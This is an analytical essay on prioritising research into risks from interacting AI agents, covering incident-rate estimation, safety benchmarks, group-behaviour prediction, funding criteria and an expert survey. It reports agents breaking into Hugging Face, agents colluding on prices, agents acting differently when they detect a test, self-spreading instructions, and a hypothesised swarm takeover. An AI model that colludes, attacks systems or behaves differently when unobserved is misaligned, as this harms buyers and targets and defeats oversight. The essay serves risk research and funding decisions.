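A test can overstate or understate a risk when its safeguards differ from those in normal use. OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Anderson, so the episode probably overstates the danger from its products. Pilot projects can understate the danger. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that people may supervise a pilot more closely than they will the finished system, which could hide coordination problems.

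Agents that recognise a test may behave better than usual because they expect someone to be watching, or worse because they think nothing is at stake. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena sometimes said they fixed prices because nothing was at stake. Since the direction of the bias is unknown, the analyst should widen her range rather than move it up or down.

Tilli points out that an agent may also appear cooperative because it is too weak to pursue a goal, which would give false reassurance about stronger agents. Of these faults, mistaking weakness for cooperation is the most likely to make an old study misleading, because models keep improving.

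### Ten incidents out of how many?

Suppose investigators know of ten cases in which one agent defrauded another. That is one fraud in every 100 dealings if agents have dealt with one another 1,000 times, but one in a million if they have done so 10 million times. Incident reports almost never include the total number of dealings, which is needed to calculate the rate.

The first number is also incomplete, because people notice only some of the cases. A better estimate is

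rate = known cases / (interactions × share of cases detected).

If people detect one fraud in 50, the ten known cases imply about 500 frauds in total. That would be half of all dealings if there were 1,000, or one in 20,000 if there were 10 million.

Counts of known incidents are misleading when some harms are detected more often than others. If companies notice half of all break-ins by agents, while buyers notice one in 10,000 overcharges, then ten known cases of each would imply 20 break-ins and 100,000 overcharges. A list of incidents would show them as equally common. OpenAI and AISI could reconstruct what their agents did because they ran the agents and had the logs. The most undercounted incidents are probably those involving agents that act for different people or organizations, because the logs are scattered among them.

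Having no known failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of 1,000 independent interactions goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million interactions a day would produce about 3,000 failures.

For a population risk, the analyst must also decide whether to count agents or populations. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's test attacked Hugging Face, or a few percent at most. But to estimate how often a population of agents commits crimes, the analyst needs to know how many comparable populations ran without incident, and no developer has published that number.

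Existing incident databases are of limited help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that reporting to them is voluntary and relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. These records would help explain why an incident happened, but estimating how often incidents happen would also require a count of the interactions without one.

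### What benchmarks and system cards cover

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine deal mainly with interaction between agents, which is more than the number for any of the other nine kinds of risk in the review.

The number makes the coverage look better than it is. All nine benchmarks test agents in isolated environments with a limited set of tools, not on live systems. Six measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. Only two of the nine had passed peer review by early 2026, and none tests failures that cascade from agent to agent. None of the 40 benchmarks checks its results against data from real incidents, and none focuses mainly on whether an agent behaves the same when a task is reworded.

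At least two of the nine make the comparison needed to show a population risk. In MultiAgentFraudBench, fraud rates roughly doubled when the fraudulent agents could collude. SafeAgents compared a single agent with a group under a central coordinator, and on one set of tasks attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against the single agent and 83.7% against the group. In a third paper, AgentLeak, checking only the system's final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also leaked information in their messages to one another.

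Results can depend on the choice of benchmark even when two benchmarks cover the same risk. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on samples from two prompt-injection benchmarks. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks succeeded about 0% of the time on one and 100% on the other. Across these two benchmarks and two others, the models' safety rankings agreed no better than chance (Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, was 0.10). Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model can be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at ignoring hidden instructions. None of the four is among the nine benchmarks on interaction, so nobody knows whether those nine agree with one another.

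Work that came out after the review's cut-off includes *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent safety and security, and *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), which evaluates the risks of communication protocols over long tasks.

Developers cover even less in system cards, the documents in which they describe their tests of new models. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. On his account, the cards published by then gave some evidence about how models compete in a simulated market, but almost none about whether agents would form groups without permission. Later cards may include more.

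### Can tests of one agent predict what a group will do?

If they could, much of this gap would matter less, because testing one agent takes few resources. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), a workshop paper by Tilli, proposes studying agents' properties instead of whole scenarios. One line of research would measure how strongly an agent has a property, such as keeping promises even when that is to its disadvantage, and another would establish how that property affects what happens when agents interact. The properties she lists include how much an agent values later rewards, which is the discount factor from the pricing example.

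The list has about 30 properties in five groups. She acknowledges that the approach could fail if researchers overlook or badly define an important property, so she would keep simulations to check whether groups behave as their members' properties predict.

Evidence from simple settings suggests that such prediction is possible if the test of the individual includes its reactions to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents what everyone else in a group thought and asked them to choose between two opinions, A and B. Let *m* be the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose A nearly always followed the same curve:

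*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias towards A. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so a tester would find that it leans towards A. When 90% of the others support B, it chooses A only 6% of the time. A group that starts there will rise to more than 95% support for B and stay there for a long time, even though every member has a bias towards A. If *h* is 0.3 instead, the group drifts back to A.

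De Marzo and colleagues measured β and *h* and used them to predict which groups would stay stuck. They tested the predictions on groups of 50 that started with 95% of the agents on the wrong side, and the predictions held up well. Erisken and colleagues found that no linear combination of individual results predicted group behaviour. The two findings are compatible because the curve is not linear and it describes an agent's response to a group.

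Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model without memories, and the agents had only two choices. In richer settings, the number of situations to test grows quickly. In the word game, an agent that remembers its last five encounters can have 1,024 (4⁵) possible memories, because each encounter has four possible pairs of choices. With ten words instead of two, it can have 10 billion. Nobody can test an office agent in every situation its colleagues might create.

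Researchers need to know which features of a situation affect agents' behavior. In the news-feed experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, agents chose almost entirely from the first few of 48 items. Among those first few items, having any likes made an item more popular, but having more likes made no consistent difference. Items far down the list went unchosen however many likes they had. A tester could therefore vary an item's position and whether it has any likes, and ignore the exact number of likes.

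Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a good explanation of this kind. The proposed rules must produce the group's behaviour, identify the process behind it, and be supported by evidence from real use. Their agents had no memory of earlier choices, so it is unclear whether the finding would meet the third condition. For now, tests of individual agents can predict how groups behave in narrow, well-understood choices, but nobody has shown that they can do this for ordinary work.

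### Experiments on whole societies of agents

Some researchers want to simulate economies of thousands or millions of agents, vary the rules on audits, transparency or negotiation, and see which societies end in crashes or concentrated power. Simulations this large may reveal forces that a small model leaves out because its designer didn't think of them. Armies have long used war games for similar reasons, and epidemiologists use simulated populations. Using AI systems to simulate people raises doubts about realism, but these experiments could use the same agents that companies plan to deploy.

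The main objection to such societies is that they are too noisy and complicated to yield general findings. Researchers could try only a tiny fraction of the possible starting conditions, and a result might hold only for the simulation that produced it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a small controlled experiment can identify a cause that a larger, more complex simulation would not. It is also hard to make the simulations more realistic safely, because giving the agents open internet access, as AISI did in its cyber tests, exposes real people to them.

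The evidence on noise is mixed. In the word game, larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, the same word won 63% of runs in small groups of GPT-4o agents and every run in the largest. But in the experiments on opinions, some groups of 50 that started with the same split of opinion ended on opposite sides. Outcomes seem to be least predictable near a tipping point, where a regulator would most want a forecast.

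Noise also makes findings expensive. Running a society of a million agents once gives only one observation of how such a society ends. Suppose a new rule cuts the share of runs that end in a crash from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 200 runs with the rule and 200 without it. At $10,000 a run, that costs $4 million. If the rule cut crashes from 80% to 10%, about ten runs of each kind would be enough. Experiments on whole societies are therefore better suited to finding large effects and unexpected failures than to fine-tuning rules.

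The two approaches can check each other. Researchers could use small experiments to predict how a large society will behave, and record the prediction before running it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar progression from simplified simulations to isolated but realistic tests and to limited pilots. If one stage's results contradict those of the stage before, the developers should find out why before they give the agents more freedom.

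## Criteria for choosing which risks to work on first

Whether to work on a harm depends on more than how good the evidence for it is. A well-documented harm may be small, or plenty of people may already be working on it. It may also be worth giving a modest grant to find out whether a poorly documented harm is real. Five organisations faced such choices in June 2026, when they offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. They were Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. In their call for proposals, they applied some of the criteria below, left out others and added one of their own.

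### How bad, how likely, how soon

Severity is how much harm follows if the event happens. For most harms, an analyst can start by multiplying the number of people affected by the loss to each, counting only the loss that interaction between agents adds. The largest harms by this measure may not be the ones that get the most news coverage. For example, an overcharge of 45 cents on each of 100 million drinks costs buyers $45 million, nine times the loss from a $5 million break-in at one hospital.

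Likelihood has to be estimated over a fixed period, such as a year. For common harms such as scams, it is the number of cases in that period, and for rare harms it is the chance of at least one. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm, provided that both describe the same event. If a cascade among trading agents has a 20% chance each year of costing $10 million and a 0.1% chance of costing $50 billion, the expected harm is $2 million plus $50 million, or $52 million a year. Multiplying the likelihood of the mild version by the cost of the severe one would give $10 billion, almost 200 times too much.

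How soon a harm is likely to happen matters because it determines how long people have to prepare. Distance alone doesn't make a harm less important, since a crash in 2032 would hurt people as much as the same crash in 2027. A later harm can be the more urgent one. If a cascade is likely in 2031 and the research takes five years, work has to start in 2026. Work on a flood of scams likely in 2028 can wait until 2027 if a filter takes six months to build.

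Sometimes the deadline for reducing a risk comes well before the harm. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* warns that the protocols agents use to communicate are spreading fast and tend to put usefulness ahead of security. Once most agents use a protocol, replacing it becomes very hard, so anyone who wants a safer one has to act before a less secure one becomes the standard, even if nobody exploits its weaknesses for years.

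An estimate of how soon a risk will arise should also specify which agents it covers. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem. Large teams of agents therefore already exist, but these agents all worked for OpenAI. The article doesn't establish what will happen when agents trained to collaborate meet strangers' agents on the internet.

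### Whether anyone can undo it

Reversibility is part of severity, but it is worth considering separately because a yearly dollar figure doesn't show it. Suppose one harm costs $100 million a year until someone finds and repairs it after two years, while another costs $20 million a year and nobody can ever repair it. The permanent harm costs a fifth as much per year, but after ten years it has done as much total damage, and it continues. An analyst who has already counted reversibility under severity should not score it again.

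To judge how reversible a harm is, it helps to ask who could undo it, how hard that would be, and how long it would remain possible. The last question matters most for gradual loss of control, which Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* describes as people keeping formal authority but losing effective control. Because this happens one task at a time, no single year is clearly the deadline for taking control back.

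In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez compare a feral technology to imported goats that escape and strip an island of its plants. They think people may be able to stop or redirect the process if they notice it early, but warn that trying to control a system nobody understands can make it more dangerous. This is a reason to prefer reversible first steps, such as limiting agents' message volume for a month and watching what happens.

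### What extra work would achieve

Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra work would solve. It depends on the approach as well as the problem. For example, insecure protocols can be addressed by building new infrastructure for agents or by testing and strengthening what they already use. Schmidt Sciences considers building new infrastructure less tractable because it would have to displace entrenched systems. An analyst who calls the problem intractable after considering only replacement would miss the more tractable approach.

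Past results are the best guide to which risks can be reduced. A short warning made agents almost immune to ideas that spread by persuasion, so some of that problem looks solvable. By contrast, nobody has shown how to stop sellers' agents from matching one another's public prices without also preventing ordinary competition.

Neglectedness is how little work a problem gets, or would get without the decision maker's contribution. Public budgets give a rough comparison. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists nearly £50 million for Scaling Trust, a programme on secure coordination between agents that is separate from ARIA's part in the $10 million call. UK AISI reports £27 million for its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites work on multi-agent security and mentions total grants of $4.5–5.5 million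 a year, though some of that may go to other fields.

These figures cover different periods and leave out what AI companies spend on the safety of their own products, which is probably much more. Still, they show that "multi-agent safety" is too broad a category for judging which risks are neglected. Scaling Trust's first projects include work on protocol design, secure sandboxes for agents, and watermarks in robots' movements. None has prices, markets or congestion in its title. A funder who saw £50 million and concluded that the whole field had enough money could overlook tacit collusion.

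### Would it survive if every agent were safe?

For population risks, there is one more criterion. Suppose developers succeeded in making every single agent safe. Would the harm still happen?

Which harms would remain if every agent were safe depends on what "safe" means, so the analyst has to define it first. Suppose a safe agent does what its principal wants, obeys the law and ignores instructions from strangers. Self-spreading instructions could not then pass from agent to agent, and OpenAI's agents would not have broken into Hugging Face. But two sellers' agents could still match each other's public prices, and 20,000 shopping agents could still arrive at a website in the same two seconds, because neither harm requires an agent to break these rules.

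The survival test is different from the membership test, which puts a harm on the list of population risks if it requires other agents. An instruction that spreads from agent to agent passes the membership test because it needs other agents to spread, but it mostly fails the survival test.

Surviving harms deserve extra weight, because nobody will solve them as a by-product of other work. Let *H* be a harm, *p* the chance that developers make single agents safe in time, and *s* the share of the harm that would remain if they did. The harm to expect without further work is

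*H* × [(1 − *p*) + *ps*].

Suppose *s* is 0.1 for self-spreading instructions and 0.9 for tacit collusion. If *p* is 0.9, the expected remainder is 19% of the first harm and 91% of the second, so the test makes a large difference. If *p* is 0.1, the remainders are 91% and 99%, and the test hardly matters. People who disagree about how much weight to give the test may be disagreeing about *p*.

### The importance, tractability and neglectedness product

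Many funders, especially in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, combine several of these criteria into one product. The good done per extra dollar equals

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollars).

The good done per dollar spent on a risk is the product of three factors: importance (good done per percent of the problem solved), tractability (percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources) and neglectedness (percent increase in resources per dollar). People can often estimate these factors more easily than their product.

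Suppose hidden overcharging by sellers' agents costs buyers $500 million a year and research on it gets $2 million, while scams by agents cost $10 billion and work on them gets $400 million. These figures and the estimates of tractability are invented.

| | Overcharging | Scams |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: good done by solving 1% of the problem | $5 million | $100 million |
| Tractability: share solved by a 1% rise in resources | 0.1% | 0.05% |
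| Neglectedness: cost of a 1% rise in resources | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Good done per extra dollar | $25 | $1.25 |

In this example, scams do 20 times as much harm as overcharging, but an extra dollar does 20 times as much good against overcharging. Scams are half as tractable, and they already get 200 times as much money, so another dollar increases their funding by a much smaller proportion.

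Importance should be an expected harm, so it includes both severity and likelihood. Nearness is not included, and neither is the survival test unless the analyst uses the remaining harm in place of *H*.

### Where the product misleads

The product estimates the good done by the next dollar, but people often apply it to large grants. It then overstates the good done, because each further 1% rise in resources costs more than the one before as the total grows. A $10 million grant for overcharging would raise resources by 500%, a sixfold increase. If each successive 1% rise solves another 0.1% of the problem, the grant solves 10 × ln 6, or about 18% of the problem, and does about $9 of good per dollar. Simply multiplying 500 by 0.1% would give 50% of the problem and $25 per dollar.

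The case for choosing neglected risks assumes that progress rises steadily with funding. If the field first needs a testbed that costs $3 million, a $1 million grant may achieve nothing while a $3 million grant may achieve a great deal, so a neglected problem can be a poor choice for a small donor who acts alone.

"Share of the problem solved" can also be hard to interpret. In the earlier example of an instruction that spread between agents, halving the chance of each infection prevented more than nine-tenths of cases. If a defence doesn't reduce *R* below 1, the instruction keeps spreading, and a tenth of the work may bring much less than a tenth of the benefit.

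Estimates based on today's budget can also be wrong when funding is about to change. In the example, the budget is $2 million, but if companies are about to spend $50 million a year on work to reduce overcharging, the good per dollar falls from $25 to about $1. If a large funder is about to leave, the estimate can be too low.

People who replace the factors with scores from one to ten also tend to count the lack of earlier work twice, because they rate a problem as both tractable and neglected if plenty of easy work is left. Some problems get little attention because able people tried them and gave up. When a problem scores high on neglectedness, the analyst should check whether this happened and, if so, ask those people why.

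Finally, the product treats each problem as separate. A testbed may prevent no harm by itself but make every other project more productive. Suppose a funder would spend $9 million on three problems and solve 5% of each. If a $2 million testbed let $9 million of research solve 8% of each, the remaining $7 million would solve about 6%, assuming results are proportional to spending. The testbed would be worth buying, but an analyst who scored it as a fourth problem would give it zero for importance.

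### How the $10 million call chooses projects

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists the funding call's eight criteria. The funders consider them together and give no weights.

1. Fit with the research agenda.
2. Scientific quality, including whether the results would generalise.
3. Potential impact on scientific understanding, or on people's ability to understand, evaluate or control the risks.
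4. Philanthropic fit, meaning that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem.
5. Feasibility within the planned time.
6. The team's expertise and available time.
7. A reasonable budget.
8. Any further conditions that a particular funder sets.

Several of these criteria correspond to factors in the product. Impact resembles importance, feasibility and expertise affect tractability, and philanthropic fit is a form of neglectedness. But the list doesn't include how severe, likely or reversible a harm is, so an excellent study of congestion could beat a mediocre study of catastrophic conflict. That makes sense for a fund that chooses between projects, but the list of funded projects will not be a ranking of risks.

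Philanthropic fit is the most distinctive criterion. Applicants have to identify a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives that explains why companies won't do the work. For example, suppose a method for tracing failures across many companies' agents would cost $3 million to develop and save each of 20 companies $500,000. Together the companies would gain $7 million after costs, but no single company will spend $3 million to save $500,000, and each would rather wait for another to pay. If one company had enough agents to save $4 million, it would have reason to develop the method alone, and a charity's $3 million would do more good elsewhere.

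Incentives also fail when those who could fix a problem profit from it. A seller has little reason to pay for research that would expose its own agents' high prices, and no single buyer loses enough to pay for it. By contrast, a bank that must refund fraud victims has a strong reason to stop agents from falling for scams.

Schmidt Sciences, in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, describes basic advances in this science as a global public good, meaning roughly that everyone can use the results whether or not they paid. It also applies this public-good criterion to applicants. For-profit companies may join a project but not lead it. Commercial product development is out of scope, though open tools are welcome.

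The test has limits, because companies may solve a problem for their own customers and leave everyone else exposed, or solve it only after years of harm. A problem also isn't important just because companies neglect it, since they neglect problems that hardly matter too.

Projects last one or two years. Grants are up to $300,000 for exploratory work and between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work. At the maximum grant sizes, $10 million would fund ten large projects or 33 small ones. Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects through yearly gifts, with each gift after the first depending on progress. This is sensible when nobody knows how tractable a problem is, because the funder can find out before committing the rest of the money.

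Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to announce their decisions in the autumn. They do not appear to have published any awards by early December. The projects that ARIA has announced under Scaling Trust are not awards from this call. Even if the projects funded by this call start promptly, most of their results will arrive in 2027 and 2028, whereas in June Shah expected the risks to become a real concern within months.

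### Why testbeds come first

The research agenda has four clusters, and the funders expect work in the later ones to build on the earlier ones.

Sandboxes and testbeds come first because researchers can't easily compare methods or measure their progress without realistic, repeatable environments. A good testbed would hold many varied agents, reproduce how the most advanced models behave, contain anything dangerous, and let others repeat the results. Its makers should also be able to say when its results apply outside it. These aims conflict, since the best models are expensive to run in large numbers. The agenda suggests studying whether small models trained to imitate the large ones could replace them in simulations.

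**The science of agent networks** is the study of how the properties of single agents affect what a population does, when new abilities or failures appear as the population grows, and how to recognise a group that acts like an agent with goals of its own.

Agent infrastructure covers ways for agents to prove who they are, build a reputation, make binding commitments and settle disputes. Familiar solutions may fail because anyone can copy an agent. For example, an agent with a ruined reputation might return under a new name.

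**Oversight and control** includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure back through many agents, and slowing or stopping a population that has become unstable.

The order reflects which work depends on other work, not how severe the harms are. For example, a cartel detector belongs to the last cluster because its makers need a testbed with known cartels to measure how many it misses.

This order is difficult in practice because the funders invited proposals in all four clusters at once, for projects of one or two years. A testbed that takes 18 months to build will arrive too late for most of the other projects. The agenda partly addresses this by encouraging teams to work together and inviting applicants in the other clusters to request the testbeds they need. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* states that the funders will favour depth over breadth, so a team need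 not build everything itself.

### What the call excludes

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten exclusions, for which the funders give three general reasons: other programmes already cover the topic, it concerns single agents, or it falls outside the call's technical focus on whole systems. The funders never cite a small risk as a reason for excluding a topic.

Some of the excluded topics are clearly large. The call excludes defences against prompt injection as single-agent safety, although prompt injection is among the most likely harms discussed so far. It also excludes solutions that rely on one principal governing all the agents. OpenAI's agents, all governed by OpenAI, did the most serious documented damage of any group so far. The call would not fund better ways for a developer to control its own test agents, which might have prevented that attack.

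Agentic inequality is harm that arises because some people have better agents than others. The funders exclude it, along with concentration of power, as a distinct agenda. In *Project Deal*, a weaker agent cost its principal about $2.50 on an item worth about $20. Suppose ten million households lost that much on each of 200 purchases a year. Each household would lose $500 a year, for a total of $5 billion, ten times the harm from overcharging in the table above. The numbers of households and purchases are invented, but nothing in the funders' exclusion rules them out. According to the notes on gradual disempowerment discussed earlier, if developers solve alignment, power is more likely to become extremely concentrated among a few people than to be lost by everyone.

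The call's exclusion of toy systems is more debatable. The funders will not fund work on classical games or simple auctions unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents with tools and memory. Many such games already exist and cost little to run, so $10 million will probably add more elsewhere. But simple games have also produced some of the clearest findings about causes. Calvano and colleagues used a simple simulated market to show how programs can learn to punish price cuts, years before anyone tested language models in shops. A researcher with a small budget may therefore reasonably choose to study simple games.

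The call also excludes policy work unless it has a technical part. Competition law generally permits tacit collusion, so changing the law might help more than any detector. Readers who treat the call's agenda as a list of the biggest risks will therefore miss some. The excluded topics may be better choices for other funders if those topics are also short of money.

### Present harms or catastrophes

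People who accept all these criteria still disagree about which risks should come first. One dispute is whether to begin with existing harms or with the worst that might happen.

The case for working on present harms first is that people can tell whether their work succeeds. A bank that tries a new defence against scams can count its losses a month later and change the defence if it fails. Researchers who work on preventing a catastrophe may spend ten years on the wrong problem without finding out. Ravetz and colleagues quote their Oxford colleague Ciaran Martin as saying that fears of "AI-induced cyber-Armageddon are overdone", though they themselves see radical uncertainty in how agents have begun to coordinate.

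Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, takes the other side. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures in which he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He thinks a takeover attempt would follow much the same course as the Hugging Face attack, except that the agents in that attack did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over.

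If the odds are about 50%, work on scams can wait. But the exception is large, because the agents were only trying to pass a test. The 50% estimate is also one expert's judgement about a world without serious precautions, and nobody can check it against past cases.

Such judgements can change which risk comes first. Suppose a takeover would do $100 trillion of harm, and a $10 million project would lower its probability by one in a million. The project would do $100 million of good. Spending the same money on preventing scams might avert a fifth of $1 billion in losses, or $200 million. But if the project lowered the probability of takeover by one in 100,000, it would do $1 billion of good, five times as much as the work on scams. No experiment could distinguish those two reductions, so evidence alone won't settle the dispute soon.

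Even if a risk is severe, research on groups of agents may not be the best response to it. Christiano's proposals include slowing AI development now, shared safety standards and international coordination, and this $10 million call could fund very little of that.

The two sides can still agree on some projects. A system that traces messages across thousands of agents would help catch a fraudster and also reveal a group of agents forming without permission. OpenAI had a warning of that sort before the Hugging Face attack and did not act on it in time. Defences that people use every day against small harms are also more likely to work against a large one.

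### Should single agents come first?

The other dispute is whether to study populations before single agents are safe. In the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one commenter argues that developers first have to give AI systems the right goals. On this view, every agent in the Hugging Face attack put its goal ahead of obeying the law and avoiding damage, and no group dynamic caused that.

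The commenter is right that agents with better goals would have stopped the attack, so the attack fails the survival test. The commenter's claim about group dynamics is much weaker, because the agents built on one another's discoveries and urged one another on.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay for Noema, Ben Bariach of Oxford and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute (2026) argue for studying populations of AI agents. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while ten carry on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

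Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential and that nobody has yet managed it, even for one family of models. They also expect safer agents to make the whole environment safer. But they want equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact, because a group of aligned agents may not itself be aligned, and because some agents will always be badly aligned or not aligned at all.

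The boat example supports only one of these reasons, because it shows obedient agents losing out to disobedient ones. If all hundred captains had cared about whales, all would have turned back and there would be no problem. An example of good agents making a bad group would need a hundred careful captains who each take a lawful catch but together deplete the stock.

It is a stronger argument about competition than it first looks, though. Suppose the disobedient boats' profits increase the ratio of disobedient to obedient boats by half each season. If disobedient boats start as 10% of the fleet, they become a majority after six seasons. If better training had cut their initial share to 1%, they would take twelve seasons, so removing nine-tenths of them at the start only doubles the time. A fine that cancels the profit from ignoring a warning would keep their share at 10% indefinitely.

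The law already applies to many of the people who deploy agents, and platforms can ban the agents themselves, so the essay exaggerates when it describes a setting without fines or reputations. But a ban has little effect if the agent can return under another name, which is one reason the $10 million funding call includes research on identity and reputation.

Other writers also argue for looking beyond single models. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, grants that the behaviour of a single model still matters, but calls it "the wrong size for this world". He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Social Europe compares the European Union's AI Act, which concentrates on evaluating individual models, to the regulators who examined individual banks before the financial crisis and missed the danger in the system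 as a whole. The comparison is a good one, but it also limits the argument, because regulators kept examining individual banks after the crisis while adding checks on the whole financial system.

None of these writers wants to abandon work on single agents, so the practical question is how to spend additional money. Suppose, using invented figures, that single-agent safety gets $1 billion a year and the safety of agent populations gets $50 million. Another $10 million would raise the first budget by 1% and the second by 20%. To justify spending it on single agents, we would have to show that the 1% rise does about as much good as the 20% rise. That may be true, particularly if *p* is very low and most harms will come from agents with bad goals. But showing that single-agent safety is essential, which Bariach and Law already accept, would not be enough.

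## Turning judgements into a ranking

An analyst who has estimates for each criterion still has to combine them into a ranking. She will also have to get many of the estimates from specialists, because nobody is an expert on all of petrol prices, power grids and nuclear bargaining. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, collected such estimates from 272 experts. It shows what they believe, but its ranking depends heavily on how the researchers defined the risks and combined the answers.

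### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the rest. Sharing reasons also clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

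The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. In later rounds the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

The panel for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had members from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. Nearly half the panel worked at universities, and only nine members worked at leading AI companies. It also included government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from large companies. Some members nominated themselves, and the study acknowledges that they may worry about AI more than other experts do.

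The 24 risks came from a catalogue that merges 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 chose multi-agent risks. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions, and again assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Finally, all the experts saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most.

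### Where multi-agent risks came

These five risks had the highest average severity without new precautions, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe in five years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
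| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five for both severity and how many experts named them as a concern. The most common concern was weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8% of the panel. With pragmatic precautions, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five risks more than 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their chance was put between 5% and 10%.

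That is still a high figure for a catastrophe. The order above it is fragile, because the five averages differ by only 0.05 points. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the results, lets readers sort the risks by the chance of catastrophe instead. In that order, false information drops to seventh or lower, because AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) overtake it.

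The ratings also predate most of the evidence on agent populations. The last round was held in the month Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel might rate multi-agent risks higher today, but it might also rate cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities higher.

Experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk, and the researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such test for severity. Experts' overall severity estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, the middle level, but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, which matters most for ranking extreme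 risks.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top result as a "one-in-five chance" that AI would either acquire the ability to produce dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale of millions of deaths. The Delphi study is more careful, describing its figures as a summary of the panel's beliefs and warning against treating them as calibrated frequencies. Its definition of catastrophe also includes a loss of $100 billion without any deaths. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, so the gap doesn't show which group is wrong. It does suggest that an analyst who borrows a probability should attach a wide range to it.

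### A separate risk, or a catalyst?

One panel member wrote that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own," and argued that familiar remedies would work, such as transparency for agents that invent their own language and controls on deployed systems for agents that coordinate cyberattacks. Others on the panel probably agreed, because the researchers chose which comments to publish partly by whether they reflected a pattern among several experts.

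*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* takes a similar approach. It describes six catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including whether the harm comes from one agent or several, whether anyone intends it, and whether it falls on outsiders.

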